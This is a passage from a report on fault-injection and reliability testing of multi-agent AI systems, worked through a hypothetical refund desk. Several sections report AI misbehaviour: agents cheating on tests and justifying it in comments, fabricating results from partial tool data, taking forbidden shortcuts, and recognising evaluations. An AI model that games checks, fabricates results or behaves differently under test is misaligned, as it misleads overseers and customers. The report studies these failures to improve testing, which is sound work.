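This plays the same role as R in the branching model. With five examples and a θ of 10%, R is 0.625 if agents pass honestly 80% of the time, and cheating dies out. If they pass honestly only 25% of the time, R is 2 and cheating grows. Honest solutions limit cheating because later agents can copy them instead. In Vaid's problems u is zero, because only a cheat can pass. This probably helps explain why cheating spread so readily there, and means his percentages may not apply where the checks are fair.

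The experiments broadly fit this account. On the full set of problems, honest solutions tended to replace cheats as work passed from agent to agent. On hard problems, some chains kept cheating long after the original source of the cheating was gone. In one chain, cheating increased as the agents added more frequent and more persuasive comments to justify the trick. When another agent combined several submissions into a final answer, that answer was almost never a cheat if an honest submission had also passed.

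Reviewing agents blocked most of the cheats but also rejected some genuine solutions. Most reviewers let more cheats through when they could see that the code had passed the tests. The refund desk's reviewer might make the same mistake if each request arrived with a note that earlier checks had approved it.

### Comparing team designs

Another way to study errors is to plant nothing and compare how teams with different layouts cope with their own mistakes. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, did this for 260 combinations of model, task set and team design in the paper's revised version. They gave every design the same tools and instructions, and the same total budget of tokens. The five designs were:

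- **Single:** one agent does everything.
- **Independent:** several agents work separately, and a program joins their answers together without comparing them.
- **Decentralised:** the agents debate with one another.
- **Centralised:** an orchestrator assigns the work and checks the results.
- **Hybrid:** an orchestrator assigns the work, but the agents can also talk to one another.

The paper's most striking figures are for "error amplification", which was 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for centralised teams. It is easy to read these as failure rates, but the paper has two measures with that name. The task-level measure is a simple ratio:

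task-level error amplification = (share of tasks the team fails) / (share of tasks a single agent fails).

The trace-level measure uses the tokens in the agents' logs to estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause. The figures of 17.2 and 4.4 are trace-level estimates.

| Design | Average success rate | Task-level ratio, calculated from these averages | Trace-level factor |
|---|---|---|---|
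| Single | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |

Kim and colleagues report a task-level ratio of about 1.1 to 1.3, slightly above most of these values, perhaps because they averaged differently. By either calculation, independent agents failed somewhat more often than a single agent. They could not have failed 17 times as often, because a single agent already failed more than half of the tasks.

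The 17.2 figure is also not evidence that mistakes spread between agents, because the independent agents exchanged no messages. Google Research's summary, *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, describes error amplification as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result, whereas the revised paper uses a token-based measure.

Kim and colleagues also built a statistical model to predict how well a given team would do. It explained 37% of the variation in success among combinations they had held back from the fitting. A simpler version, which used only the AI model's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents, explained 36%, so all the measures of coordination together added about one percentage point. The trace-level factor had no detectable effect by itself, but it did in combination with the single agent's success rate. The analysis was not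 well suited to finding an effect, because each design had the same value of the factor for all six task sets, leaving only five values to compare.

The type of task mattered far more than these averages suggest. Central coordination raised the success rate by 81% on financial analysis, where agents could research different parts of a question at the same time, but lowered it by 50% on a planning game in which each step depended on the one before. Every design had the same token budget, so teams that used tokens on messages had fewer left for the task.

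The paper's breakdown of error types gives better evidence about what an orchestrator catches. The rate of errors in which an agent left out information it needed was 24.1% with independent agents and 8.3% with a central orchestrator. For numerical errors, which include mistakes in converting units, the rates were 23.2% and 18.3%. An orchestrator at the refund desk might therefore be quite good at noticing that a summary has no order total, but much worse at noticing that the total is in pence.

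### Why the findings on layout seem to conflict

The results of these studies seem to conflict on how to connect agents, mostly because the studies used different faults and measures. In the message experiments by Zhou and colleagues, a second path to the decision-maker raised success under faults from about 3% to 53%. In the experiments by Xie and colleagues, agents that could all read one another adopted a false notice almost at once. A central agent reduced some errors in one study and spread errors to the whole team in another.

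| Study | What went wrong | What the researchers counted | Result with a central agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Messages lost or damaged good evidence | Tasks completed with full evidence | 3.2% succeeded |
| Xie and colleagues | One agent had a false notice | Agents that relied on it | 100% from the hub, 10% to 16% from a worker |
| Kim and colleagues | Agents made their own mistakes | Tasks completed; extra work in the logs | 46.3% succeeded, about the same as a single agent |

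An extra path between agents can replace good information lost on the way, but it also carries an agent's own mistakes. Zhou and colleagues found the first effect when they damaged messages after an agent had written them, and Xie and colleagues found the second when they planted the error in the agent itself.

For a central agent, the important difference is where the error starts. The orchestrators that Kim and colleagues studied could check mistakes that came up from the workers, and the low adoption of notices given to workers in the star frameworks points the same way. When the hub itself held the false notice, nobody stood above it to object. Suppose that a false notice is equally likely to reach any of the four agents in LangGraph. Average adoption would then be

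¼ × 100% + ¾ × 9.7% ≈ 32%.

If half of all false notices reached the hub first, the average would be about 55%. That case may be closer to how the refund desk works, since the orchestrator reads every customer's message first.

Checking work is also different from repairing it. The supervisors in the experiments by Zhou and colleagues usually failed because they had no way to replace lost evidence.

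Findings can seem to conflict because they measure different things, even when the systems behave consistently. In CrewAI, every agent adopted the notice in the hub's instructions, but the disguised messages corrupted fewer than half of the final results. The errors were delivered differently, but the measures also differ. The first is the share of agents that relied on an error, and the second is the share of final results that were wrong. For example, an agent at the refund desk could repeat an outdated returns address throughout a case without changing the amount of the refund.

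None of these studies tested both kinds of fault at both the centre and the edge of a team on the same tasks. A company could do this for its own system with four small tests. It would remove a line from a correct message in two of them and plant a wrong order total in the other two, starting each fault once at the orchestrator and once at the records agent. If it counted both the wrong refunds and the agents that relied on the fault, it could tell whether the layout had stopped the error from spreading or had only kept it from affecting the payment.

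## An evaluation plan, step by step

Before releasing the refund desk, the shop must decide whether the system is ready, needs a repair, or needs different connections between its parts. The ten steps below lead to that decision. They combine published practice with this report's own proposals, which have no track record yet.

| Step | From published practice | Proposed here |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Map the parts and loops | A map of which part changes something that another reads | Adding staff and outside companies to the map |
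| 2. Choose the losses to prevent | STPA's losses and constraints | A limit in money for each loss |
| 3. Define the steady state | A measurable normal output | Correct refunds and total money paid |
| 4. Choose the faults | Past outages, with an expected response to each fault | At least one believable but wrong reply from every tool |
| 5. Test parts, pairs and the whole | Load tests of each part, and tests of the whole workflow | A small test for every connection |
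| 6. Match faulted runs with clean runs | The same tasks and the same software path | Results with and without the faults that changed nothing |
| 7. Combine faults and raise the load | Load tests during failures | Choosing pairs from the loops on the map |
| 8. Remove the fault and watch | Watching the return from an overload | Checking shared memory for leftover errors |
| 9. Stop dangerous tests | Automatic stop conditions | Comparing stopping time with the speed of spread |
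| 10. Decide | Written acceptance criteria | "Redesign" as a separate result |

The team should start by testing an isolated copy of the desk with a mock payments tool, following the staged approach that the Gradient Institute recommends.

### Map the loops and choose the losses

Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, draw an arrow from one component to another whenever the first changes something the second reads. At the refund desk, an arrow runs from the records agent to the database, because each lookup lengthens the database's queue. Another arrow runs back with the reply. The finished map has at least three loops:

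- The records agent queries the database and reads its replies.
- The orchestrator assigns a case to the records agent, whose note in shared memory reaches the policy agent, whose decision returns to the orchestrator.
- The payments agent submits a request to the reviewer, and a rejection goes back through the orchestrator to the payments agent.

Most loops are harmless. According to Farahbakhsh and colleagues, a metastable failure needs a loop of parts that would each settle down if left alone, but whose attempts to settle disturb one another. The team can therefore record what every part in each loop does when something goes wrong. The retry loop between the records agent and the database should come first. The map should also show the finance office and the card company's fraud monitor, since both can react to what the agents do.

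The losses, taken from the STPA analysis, are paying too much, paying twice, and failing to pay a refund the shop owes. The shop should decide how much of each it can accept. It might accept £500 of late refunds in a day but no refund larger than the original payment.

### Define normal operation

The team should measure the steady state by both the share of refunds that are correct and the total amount paid, because the share alone can hide an expensive mistake. Suppose the desk owes 400 refunds of £45 each. If it pays one as £4,500, 99.75% are still correct, but the total rises from £18,000 to £22,455. The team should also add up the size of every error, because overpayments and underpayments can cancel out in the total.

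A case that the desk hands to a person is much less harmful than a wrong payment. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) make a similar distinction in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, sorting each result into a correct answer, a fabricated one, or an honest failure in which the agent gives no result or reports that the data is unavailable. Across 2,100 runs with faulty tools, four agents answered correctly 45.6% of the time, fabricated 17.3% and failed honestly 37.1%.

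Two language models used as graders agreed on 94% of runs when they compared final answers with the known truth, but on only 67% when they labelled the agents' behaviour with categories such as "drift" or "retry loop". This is another reason to grade refunds against the card company's records and to use behaviour labels only to help explain the results.

### Choose the faults

Six faults would make a reasonable start, since the loops, the unsafe actions from STPA and the outages described earlier suggest far more than a team can test. AWS compares an experiment without acceptance criteria to "an interesting demo", so the table pairs each fault with its expected response.

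| Fault | Expected response |
|---|---|
| The database takes 30 seconds to reply. | At most four lookups per case, and normal service within 15 minutes of the repair |
| The database returns only half of an order. | The case goes to a person. |
| The order total arrives in pence. | The payments server blocks the refund. |
| A payment succeeds but its confirmation is lost. | The desk checks the payment and does not send it again. |
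| The records agent restarts without its notes. | It takes no new cases until it has reloaded them. |
| Shared memory contains a false refund rule. | The policy agent checks the shop's official rules. |

The tests include half-empty replies because agents often fabricate answers when they receive them. In experiments by Kaynar and colleagues, agents did so in 38.3% of runs when a tool returned partial data, but in only 15.3% when the system denied them permission. One agent received half the rows of a table, added them up and reported revenue of $32,000 when the true figure was $48,750. A partial reply looks normal, as does an incomplete message between agents. When the data was partial or malformed, agents repeated the call at most once in 91% of runs.

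The next faults to add could include human errors. Google Cloud's *Perform testing for recovery from failures* recommends testing wrong permissions and other misconfigurations. Google also suggests cutting off services that seem unimportant, for example by making them never respond. A tool that only suggests polite wording for the customer's email could hold up every refund if the orchestrator waits for it.

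### Test the parts, the pairs and the whole

Each part has its own breaking point, so Google advises loading each one separately until it breaks. A healthy component rejects excess requests and keeps doing useful work at about the same rate. For an agent, the team would raise the number of simultaneous cases and check the amounts as well as the speed, since some errors in software that stores notes or other data appear only under heavy load. However, AWS lists testing parts only in isolation as a common mistake.

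The proposed pair tests are meant to fill the gap between testing one part and testing the whole system. For each arrow on the map, the team connects the two parts it joins and replaces everything else with recorded replies. The records agent and the database are enough to produce a retry loop, and the payments agent and the payments server are enough to produce a double refund. When a pair fails, the team has only one connection to investigate. If every pair passes and the whole system still fails, the team should look next at the longer loops and the total load.

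Small tests can reveal a lot about overload. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* reports that models of three or fewer servers could reproduce many overload problems at a large cloud company. The company's engineers could find these problems within hours instead of weeks, while a single full load test can take a day or more to set up and run.

### Match the runs and check that the fault happened

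Every run with an injected fault needs a matching clean run with the same customer message, database contents, memory, model version and demand. Zhou and colleagues sent their clean runs through the same injection software, set to change nothing, so that the software itself could not cause a difference between the runs.

The team should run the clean version twice to see how much its results vary without a fault. When Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026, *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*) repeated an experiment with the models' deliberate randomness turned off, up to 4 of 120 results still changed. So a fault that appears to spoil 3% of refunds may have had no effect.

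Some planned faults never take effect. In the study by Kaynar and colleagues, the agent never made the targeted call in 118 of 2,100 runs. The partial-data fault occurred in 307 runs but changed nothing in 84 of them (27%), for example because the reply already had only one row. At that rate, a true loss of 40 percentage points would be measured as 29.

Kaynar and colleagues kept these runs in their results, while Zhou and colleagues excluded faults that never reached their target. The shop should report both figures, because keeping the runs understates the harm of the fault and excluding them can leave out cases in which an agent skipped the lookup and guessed.

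### Combine faults and raise the load

Six faults make 15 pairs. Testing every pair at three levels of demand, with 400 cases at each level, would take 18,000 runs. A first round with 30 cases at each level would take 1,350 runs. That round would reveal only large effects, but the team could then run the 400-case tests on just the few combinations of faults and demand that had the worst results.

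If there are still too many pairs to test, the map can narrow the choice to the two most promising kinds. One is two faults on the same loop, such as a slow database and a restarted records agent. The other is a fault combined with the failure of the check that should catch it, such as an order total in pence and an unavailable payment limit.

Google Cloud recommends running load tests alongside failure scenarios and making the scenarios gradually more severe. For the refund desk, the three levels of demand could be a quiet morning, a busy afternoon, and 20% more than the busiest hour on record. The team needs to run all four versions of the test (no fault, each fault alone, and both together) at the same level of demand, or it cannot separate the effect of the paired faults from the effect of the load.

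### Remove the fault and watch

A test that ends when the fault ends cannot detect a metastable failure. The recovery test continues in six stages:

1. Hold demand at a fixed level until the desk is in its steady state.
2. Introduce the fault, first briefly and in later runs for longer.
3. Remove the fault and confirm on every machine that it has gone.
4. Keep demand at its original level and watch for a period chosen in advance.
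5. If the desk does not recover, lower demand in steps until it does, and record that level.
6. Restore full demand and keep watching.

Two of the questions behind this test come from Google: whether a component can leave its degraded state without human help, and how far load must fall before it stabilises. The test has to vary the length of the fault because a system may recover from a short fault but not from a longer one, as in Huang and colleagues' database experiment. Farahbakhsh and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated server that could handle 35 requests per time step and normally received 30.

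The watching period must be long enough to distinguish a slow recovery from no recovery. In a simulation from *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*, demand roughly doubled for 200 seconds, and the queue was still full 600 seconds after demand returned to normal. When the researchers instead reduced demand from 9.5 requests a second to 8, the queue cleared quickly. They also found that recovery time rises steeply as a system approaches the range in which it can get stuck. A desk that recovers in 14 minutes passes a 15-minute limit but may be close to not recovering at all.

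The team should also count the desk as recovered only after the steady state has lasted for some time, perhaps an hour. Farahbakhsh and colleagues describe an incident at a large gaming platform in which the number of active servers kept rising and falling. A tester who checked only when the number was high would have seen a healthy system.

Faulty content needs an extra check because copies of it can remain after the source is repaired. Suppose the tester changes the order totals back from pence to pounds. The database is now correct, but false summaries may remain in shared memory. The team can send half of the new cases to a desk with the old memory and half to a desk with a clean memory. If only the desk with the old memory makes mistakes, the false summaries are sustaining the failure, and repairing the database will not end it.

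### Measures and a worked example

The formulas below turn the logs into comparable numbers. A "loss" is the percentage-point drop in the share of correct refunds compared with the matched clean runs.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Average cascade size | all failures traced to the fault / failures the fault caused directly |
| Further failures per failure | failures caused by other failures / all failures traced to the fault |
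| Traffic amplification | calls per case with the fault / calls per case without it |
| Time to detection | time of the first relevant alarm − time the fault took effect |
| Time to recovery | start of the lasting steady state − time the fault ended |
| Interaction effect | loss with both faults − (loss with the first alone + loss with the second alone) |

The following results are invented. Each row represents 400 separate cases at the same level of demand.

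| Condition (invented data) | Correct refunds | Failures caused directly | All failures traced to the fault | Database calls per case | First alarm | Recovery after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 392 (98%) | – | – | 1.2 | – | – |
| Slow database | 380 (95%) | 16 | 20 | 2.1 | 2 min | 3 min |
| Restarted records agent | 372 (93%) | 24 | 36 | 1.5 | None | 1 min |
| Both | 312 (78%) | 60 | 210 | 9.6 | 11 min | Not within 60 min |

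With both faults, the average cascade contains 210 / 60 = 3.5 failures. Other failures caused 150 of the 210, so each failure caused about 0.71 more on average. The branching formula gives the same cascade size, since 1 / (1 − 0.71) is about 3.5. Database traffic rose by a factor of 9.6 / 1.2 = 8. The team should also report the first generation of failures separately.

The losses are 3 points for the slow database, 5 for the restarted agent and 20 for both. The interaction effect is therefore

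20 − (3 + 5) = 12 percentage points.

Either fault alone looks tolerable, but together they cause errors in one in five refunds that would otherwise have been correct. Judging by the traffic, this probably happens because the restarted agent repeats old lookups while the database can't keep up.

Zero is a sensible baseline for the interaction only when the separate losses are small. Suppose two independent faults each spoil half of all cases. Together they spoil 75% rather than 100%, so the formula gives −25 points even though neither fault protects against the other. For severe faults, the team should compare the result with the share of cases that would survive both faults if they were independent.

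**Averages and rare cascades.** In one system, half of all cascades have two failures and half have three. In another, 396 cascades out of 400 stop at the first failure and four reach 151 failures. In both systems, the average cascade has 2.5 failures, and each failure causes an average of 0.6 more. The shop could tolerate the first system but perhaps not the second, so it should report the median, the largest cascade and the largest sum of money lost along with the average.

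Seyedghorban and colleagues found a similar gap when they delayed one message by a second in ChatDev, a team of agents that writes software. They divided the extra running time by the length of the delay and got an average of 59.2 but a median of only 6.6, so a minority of very slow runs dominated the average. Ordinary variation could also inflate these ratios. If two clean runs often differ by a minute, a one-second delay can seem to have grown sixtyfold. Applying the same calculation to pairs of clean runs would show how much of the increase is noise.

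A silent failure has no detection time, so leaving such failures out of the results would make a poor monitor look fast. The team should report the share of failures that nobody detected, along with the median detection time for the rest.

### How many runs are enough

The upper limit of about 1% for 300 independent runs without a failure comes from a short calculation. It is the 95% upper bound, the rate p at which 300 successes in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

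(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 1%.

If no run fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is roughly three divided by the number of runs. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand would therefore take about 3,000 runs without a failure.

These calculations require independent runs, and repeats of the same case are not independent. If the desk handles one customer's message correctly, it will probably do so again. A standard correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of repeats per case and ρ is the correlation between repeats. Suppose the team runs 30 cases ten times each and ρ is 0.5:

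300 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 55.

The 300 runs provide about as much information as 55 independent ones, so the upper bound rises from 1% to about 5%. Cases that share a memory can also affect one another, so the team should reset the memory between runs or count each session as one run.

If the results include failures, the team can account for repeated runs of the same case by resampling. It repeatedly draws cases at random from the results, keeping all runs of a case together, and recalculates the loss each time to see how much it varies. Zhou and colleagues did this 10,000 times. Resampling doesn't help if there were no failures, because every resample will also have none.

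Detecting an interaction takes about four times as many runs in total as detecting a single loss of the same size, because the calculation combines four uncertain percentages instead of two. In the invented example, the 95% interval around 12 points runs from about 7 to 17 if the four groups are independent. With 120 problems in each condition, Bu and colleagues had an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of 16 to 18 points, depending on the model. With similar variability, detecting an interaction of 12 points would take about 240 cases per condition, and detecting one of 5 points would take about 1,400.

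Rare cascades are even harder to detect. If one fault in 400 causes a very large cascade, 100 tests have a 78% chance of missing it. A 95% chance of seeing at least one takes about 1,200 tests.

### Record enough to trace the failure

The team knows where it injected the fault but not how the fault spread, so the log needs enough detail to connect each failure to the one before it.

| Event | What to record |
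|---|---|
| Whole run | Case, software and model versions, each agent's instructions and tools, level of demand |
| Agent step | Agent, time, everything it received, everything it produced |
| Message | Sender, receiver, identification number, content as sent and as delivered |
| Tool call | Tool, arguments, reply, status, and whether it repeats an earlier call |
| Shared memory | Who wrote each note, in which case, and who read it later |
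| Injected fault | Type, place, start, end, and whether it changed anything |

Most of these fields appear in the tool by Seyedghorban and colleagues or in the experiments by Zhou and colleagues. This plan adds the history of each note, because without it a false note could link two cases that seem unrelated.

Leaving the agents' inputs out of the records hurts diagnosis the most. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failed runs and tested how well language models could find the decisive step. Their main method was right 30% of the time with full records, 19% without the agents' inputs, and 17% without the inputs or the system's configuration. Letting the method rerun the system from a suspect step raised accuracy from 30% to 33%.

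*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) reports better results, although its tests are not directly comparable. Its method estimates which earlier messages each step relied on, then checks whether the step introduced an error, passed one on or repaired one. Averaged over five sets of failed runs, it found the right step 57.6% of the time and the right agent 66.8% of the time. It found the right step in 81% of one set of injected failures, but in only 31% of a set of natural failures from a similar system. Automatic attribution can suggest where to look, but the team shouldn't rely on it alone to count cascades.

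A team with matched runs can do a more dependable check. It replaces one suspect output in the faulted run with the version from the clean run, then continues from there. If the later failure disappears in most repeats, the suspect output probably caused it. This check applies the repair test for cascades to one link at a time, and the team uses the results to count direct and further failures.

Anyone judging a diagnostic tool should hide the injection record from it. Guo and colleagues had to clean one set of runs because a leftover log field revealed the injected step in 636 of 811 cases. The team also has to define the source of a failure. Guo and colleagues look for the earliest error whose correction would have saved the run, which in the pence example is the records agent's summary. Chen and colleagues would blame the reviewer if checking the total was its job, because the run was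 still recoverable until the reviewer missed the mistake. Both answers are useful to the shop, so the log should record the origin and the missed check separately.

### Stop before the damage outruns the test

Stop conditions matter most once a test can reach real customers or real money. The desk should halt a test when any of these happens:

- The total sum paid in error reaches a fixed limit.
- The number of emails, payments or other permanent actions reaches a fixed limit.
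- Calls to the database exceed four times their normal rate.
- Any effect appears outside the test group.

A condition is useful only if the stop comes faster than the spread. Let each failure cause R more after a delay of g minutes, and let T be the time from the first failure until everything has stopped. About n = T / g generations of failure then occur, and the total is

1 + R + R² + … + Rⁿ.

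If R is 2 and a new generation of failures occurs every 30 seconds, stopping the cascade after one minute allows 7 failures, while stopping it after five minutes allows 2,047, if the system has that many parts or cases to affect. If R is 0.7, the total never exceeds about 3.3, no matter how late the cascade is stopped.

The same comparison works for money. A shop that pays 10,000 refunds a day pays about seven a minute. If a units error adds £4,455 to each, a five-minute delay in stopping costs about £155,000. To keep the loss below £10,000, the team would have to stop within 19 seconds. A person can't react that fast, so the payments server should check the limit before every payment. Sending test cases more slowly would also help.

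Automatic monitors can shorten the delay. *CASPIAN* (Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues, 2026) estimates after each turn how strongly agents are influencing one another through messages, memory, tools and actions. It raises an alarm when this influence grows and spreads in a coordinated way, then identifies the agent where the trouble began and the agents that amplified it or passed it on. The reported increase in running time is less than 1%. However, the monitor was designed for attacks, and some cascades unfold within a single turn, so a monitor that checks between turns could not prevent a payment made during one.

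Removing the injected fault may not stop a cascade, as the recovery test shows, so the stop command also has to halt the agents, cancel waiting requests and block new payments. The team should try the command on a healthy system first. If the team stops a test early, it should record the cascade as "at least" the size reached, or the results will understate the worst cascades.

### Fix the decision rule before the test

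The shop should write its decision rule before anyone sees a result. The thresholds below are examples, and another business would choose different ones.

| Result | Condition | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Under each fault and chosen pair, at most two overpayments in 630 separate cases, at least 90% correct refunds, and recovery within 15 minutes at full demand | The desk moves to the next stage of testing. |
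| Fail | The desk misses a threshold, and none of the conditions for a redesign applies. | The team repairs the fault and repeats the test. |
| Redesign | The desk does not recover after the fault ends, each failure causes one or more others, or the whole 95% interval for an interaction lies above 5 points. | The team changes the connections and starts again from the map. |

A redesign is a separate result because repairing one part may leave the loop in place. If an interval includes the threshold, the team can add a number of runs fixed in advance, but it shouldn't keep adding runs until the answer looks right.

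The rule itself needs a test. Bu and colleagues wrote down what results would disprove their explanation, then simulated the rule to see whether it could ever do so. They are also open about a weakness, which is that they had already seen the main averages when they fixed their analysis plan. The shop can check its limit on overpayments with simple arithmetic:

| Overpayments allowed | Separate cases | Chance that a desk with a true rate of 1% passes | Chance that a desk with a true rate of 0.1% passes |
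|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 5% | 74% |
| 1 | 475 | 5% | 92% |
| 2 | 630 | 5% | 97% |

All three versions protect equally well against a bad desk, but the one that looks strictest rejects a good desk about a quarter of the time. Even with 630 cases, if a good desk takes ten such tests, it has only about a 77% chance of passing them all.

Under this rule, the desk needs a redesign, because in the invented results it did not recover within an hour when both faults were present, and the interval for the interaction lies above 5 points. One option is to allow retries at only one level. Another is to have the database prioritize first attempts over retries, which Farahbakhsh and colleagues consider better than making clients wait longer and longer between attempts.

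The team should test the new design on the same cases and faults as the old one. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) compares recovery methods this way, using the same tasks, fault schedule and success criteria for each. The team also needs some new cases, because it may have fitted its repair to the old ones.

The redesigned desk also needs its own clean runs, because a redesign can raise accuracy even without a fault. Bu and colleagues injected a wrong step into a four-stage team of agents solving mathematics problems, in which each later agent saw only the previous agent's output. With one model, showing the later agents the original problem raised accuracy by 39 points with the fault and 30 points without it. The 9-point difference was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, so the test did not clearly show that the change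 made the team more robust. Without the fault, the original team solved 57% of the problems, while a single call to the same model solved 83%, so the best redesign may have fewer agents.

An added check can also do harm by rejecting correct answers. Kaynar and colleagues built a monitor that, in an early version, used a language model to judge whether each final answer was fabricated. Of its 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones. They then replaced most of this judgement with code that compared the answer with the tools' replies. With the revised monitor, fabricated answers fell from 17.3% to 10.8% of faulted runs, and correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%.

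## Whether test results hold in live use, and the risks of testing

When the refund desk passes the shop's decision rule, the result applies to an isolated copy of the desk, running one version of a model on cases the team chose. The live desk has different traffic and neighbouring systems, and its agents may not behave the same way. Testing under more realistic conditions reduces these differences but gives the agents more opportunity to do real harm.

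### Traffic and shared resources

A small sandbox can lack the conditions that sustain a failure. The Azure OpenAI outage of September 2026, for example, involved peak-hour traffic, another service's emptied caches and many retrying clients. A sandbox may also reach its model by a different route than the live system does. Microsoft may send Azure OpenAI requests to several regions, depending on the option the customer chose, so a test that uses the single-region option reveals little about a live desk that uses the global one.

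Sandbox tests can easily miss the effects of shared quotas. Suppose the model provider allows the shop 1,000 calls a minute. The refund desk normally makes 250 and the chat assistant makes 600. A slow database triples the refund desk's calls to 750. All 750 go through in a sandbox with its own quota, but in live use the two systems make 1,350 calls in total. The provider then rejects calls from both, and their retries add to the overload.

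One remedy is to replay real traffic. The team records the customer messages from a busy afternoon and sends them to the test desk at the original times. But a recording doesn't change in response to the test. Live customers write again when their refunds are late, which adds work when the desk is already behind. The team should therefore remove repeat messages from the recording and generate new ones based on how long each refund takes in the test. The desk also needs a working copy of the database, since its agents may make different queries from those made on the recorded afternoon.

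In a shadow deployment, the new desk receives a copy of every live request while the existing system continues to handle the originals. This exposes the desk to odd cases that no tester would have invented. However, its payments are never sent, so no fraud monitor reacts to them and no customer complains. A shadow desk can also disrupt the live system. If it shared the live quota in the example, its 250 calls a minute would raise normal traffic from 850 to 1,100, over the limit.

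Small live trials include the real outside systems, but they can hide overload. In the invented results from the evaluation plan, two faults together raised database calls per case eightfold. If only 1% of cases go to the faulted desk, total database traffic becomes

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 8 = 1.07 times normal.

A 7% increase would hardly affect the database, although the database would probably fail if every case behaved this way. The team can give the trial group its own database with about 1% of the normal capacity, so that the group's extra calls have a proportionate effect. This also protects the other customers. But a database on one small server won't reproduce how load moves between servers when one fails.

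### When a result expires

Findings about agents can go out of date within days. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a case from November 2026. A writer on the forum LessWrong had reported that models often keep cheating when they are obviously being tested, and four days later results from a new model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, contradicted this. On a task built to tempt models into a forbidden shortcut, Fable 5.1 took the shortcut in 57% of runs and Fable 5.2 in 34%.

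Anthropic found a larger difference in a simulated security exercise, where Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Mythos 5.1. Both updates did better on these tests, but a shop that had designed its checks around the older model's mistakes would still need to test again, because the new version might make different ones.

The map of connections can limit how much the team has to repeat.

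| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New model version | Every agent that uses the model, and the whole system |
| New instructions for one agent | That agent, its connections and every loop it belongs to |
| New tool, permission or data format | The tool with each agent that uses it, including wrong and partial replies |
| New retry rule, timeout or health check | Recovery after a fault at full demand |
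| Demand above the highest tested level, or a smaller quota | Load and recovery |
| New outside company, or a change to its systems | The map, then the connection to that company |
| A live failure that the tests did not predict | The choice of faults, then the affected loops |

To detect unannounced changes, the team could run 100 fresh test cases with known answers each day. If the desk normally gets 2% wrong, an alarm set at six errors would go off by chance about once every two months. If the true error rate rose to 8%, the alarm would have about an 82% chance of catching it on the first day. These figures assume that errors are independent. The daily check cannot replace the full tests, because it doesn't introduce faults or heavy load.

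Slow changes can also make test results out of date, even if nobody has deliberately changed the system. Shared memory fills up, demand grows, and the person in the finance office who used to question large refunds may leave. Every result should therefore have an expiry date.

### Agents that suspect a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the technical document released with the model in November 2026, reports signs of it in 43% of transcripts from an automated audit, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. An investigator examined each transcript using interpretability tools, which analyse the model's internal activity, and a judge scored how clearly awareness of a test had shaped one of the model's choices. The 43% are the transcripts that scored at least six out of ten.

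Counting only the cases in which a model says it suspects a test could underestimate how often models suspect one. In June 2026 Anthropic described evaluation awareness in Mythos 5 as significant and not always verbalised. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reported findings by Neo Research that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also tell when they are being evaluated.

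None of this shows whether a model behaves better or worse in a test than in live use, which is the main objection in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). The system card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of evaluation awareness's effect on behavior, so a reader cannot tell how far to adjust the other safety results.

Two OpenAI researchers, Hsu and Arnesen (2026), found that all six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in similar live situations. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. The result is the opposite of what we would expect if models behaved well only when they thought someone was watching. The gaps were largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test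 was measuring.

Telling the agents only that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference, but describing what the evaluation measured changed their success rates substantially. Correct and incorrect descriptions had opposite effects.

The experiment by peralice seems to conflict with this. Adding the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour" cut Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, but barely changed Fable 5.1's, from 57% to 53%. That line also hints at the purpose of the test, so the two results may be compatible. The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. Fable 5.2 still cheated on an ordinary programming benchmark with exploitable flaws, so good behaviour on an obvious trap may not carry over to an ordinary badly designed task.

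In the refund desk example, a customer called "Test User 17" is an obvious sign of a test. The fault itself is a less obvious one. A £4,500 refund on a £45 order may lead an agent to treat the run as a test, while the matched clean run looks normal. The difference between the two runs would then include the effect of the agent detecting a test as well as the effect of the fault.

The team can estimate how much knowing about a test changes the agents' behavior by running the same cases in three versions. In the first, the agents get no added text. In the second, they are told that they are in a test, and in the third, they are also told what it measures. If the results differ, the team should report the whole range. If the results are similar, that is weaker evidence of no effect than it appears, because the agents may have guessed the purpose in every version. Cases based on real customer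 messages, with the personal details replaced, should give fewer clues.

Evaluation awareness could change whether the policy agent questions a wrong total. The payments server is ordinary software, so evaluation awareness cannot change whether it blocks a refund larger than the original payment. This is a good reason to put the most important limits in ordinary software.

### Failures that cross company boundaries

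The shop cannot inject faults into the card company's fraud monitor without permission. It can build an imitation from the published rules, but the imitation will reproduce only the reactions the shop already knows about. If nobody outside the card company knows that five similar requests trigger a block, the shop's tests will miss the loop between retries and blocked refunds.

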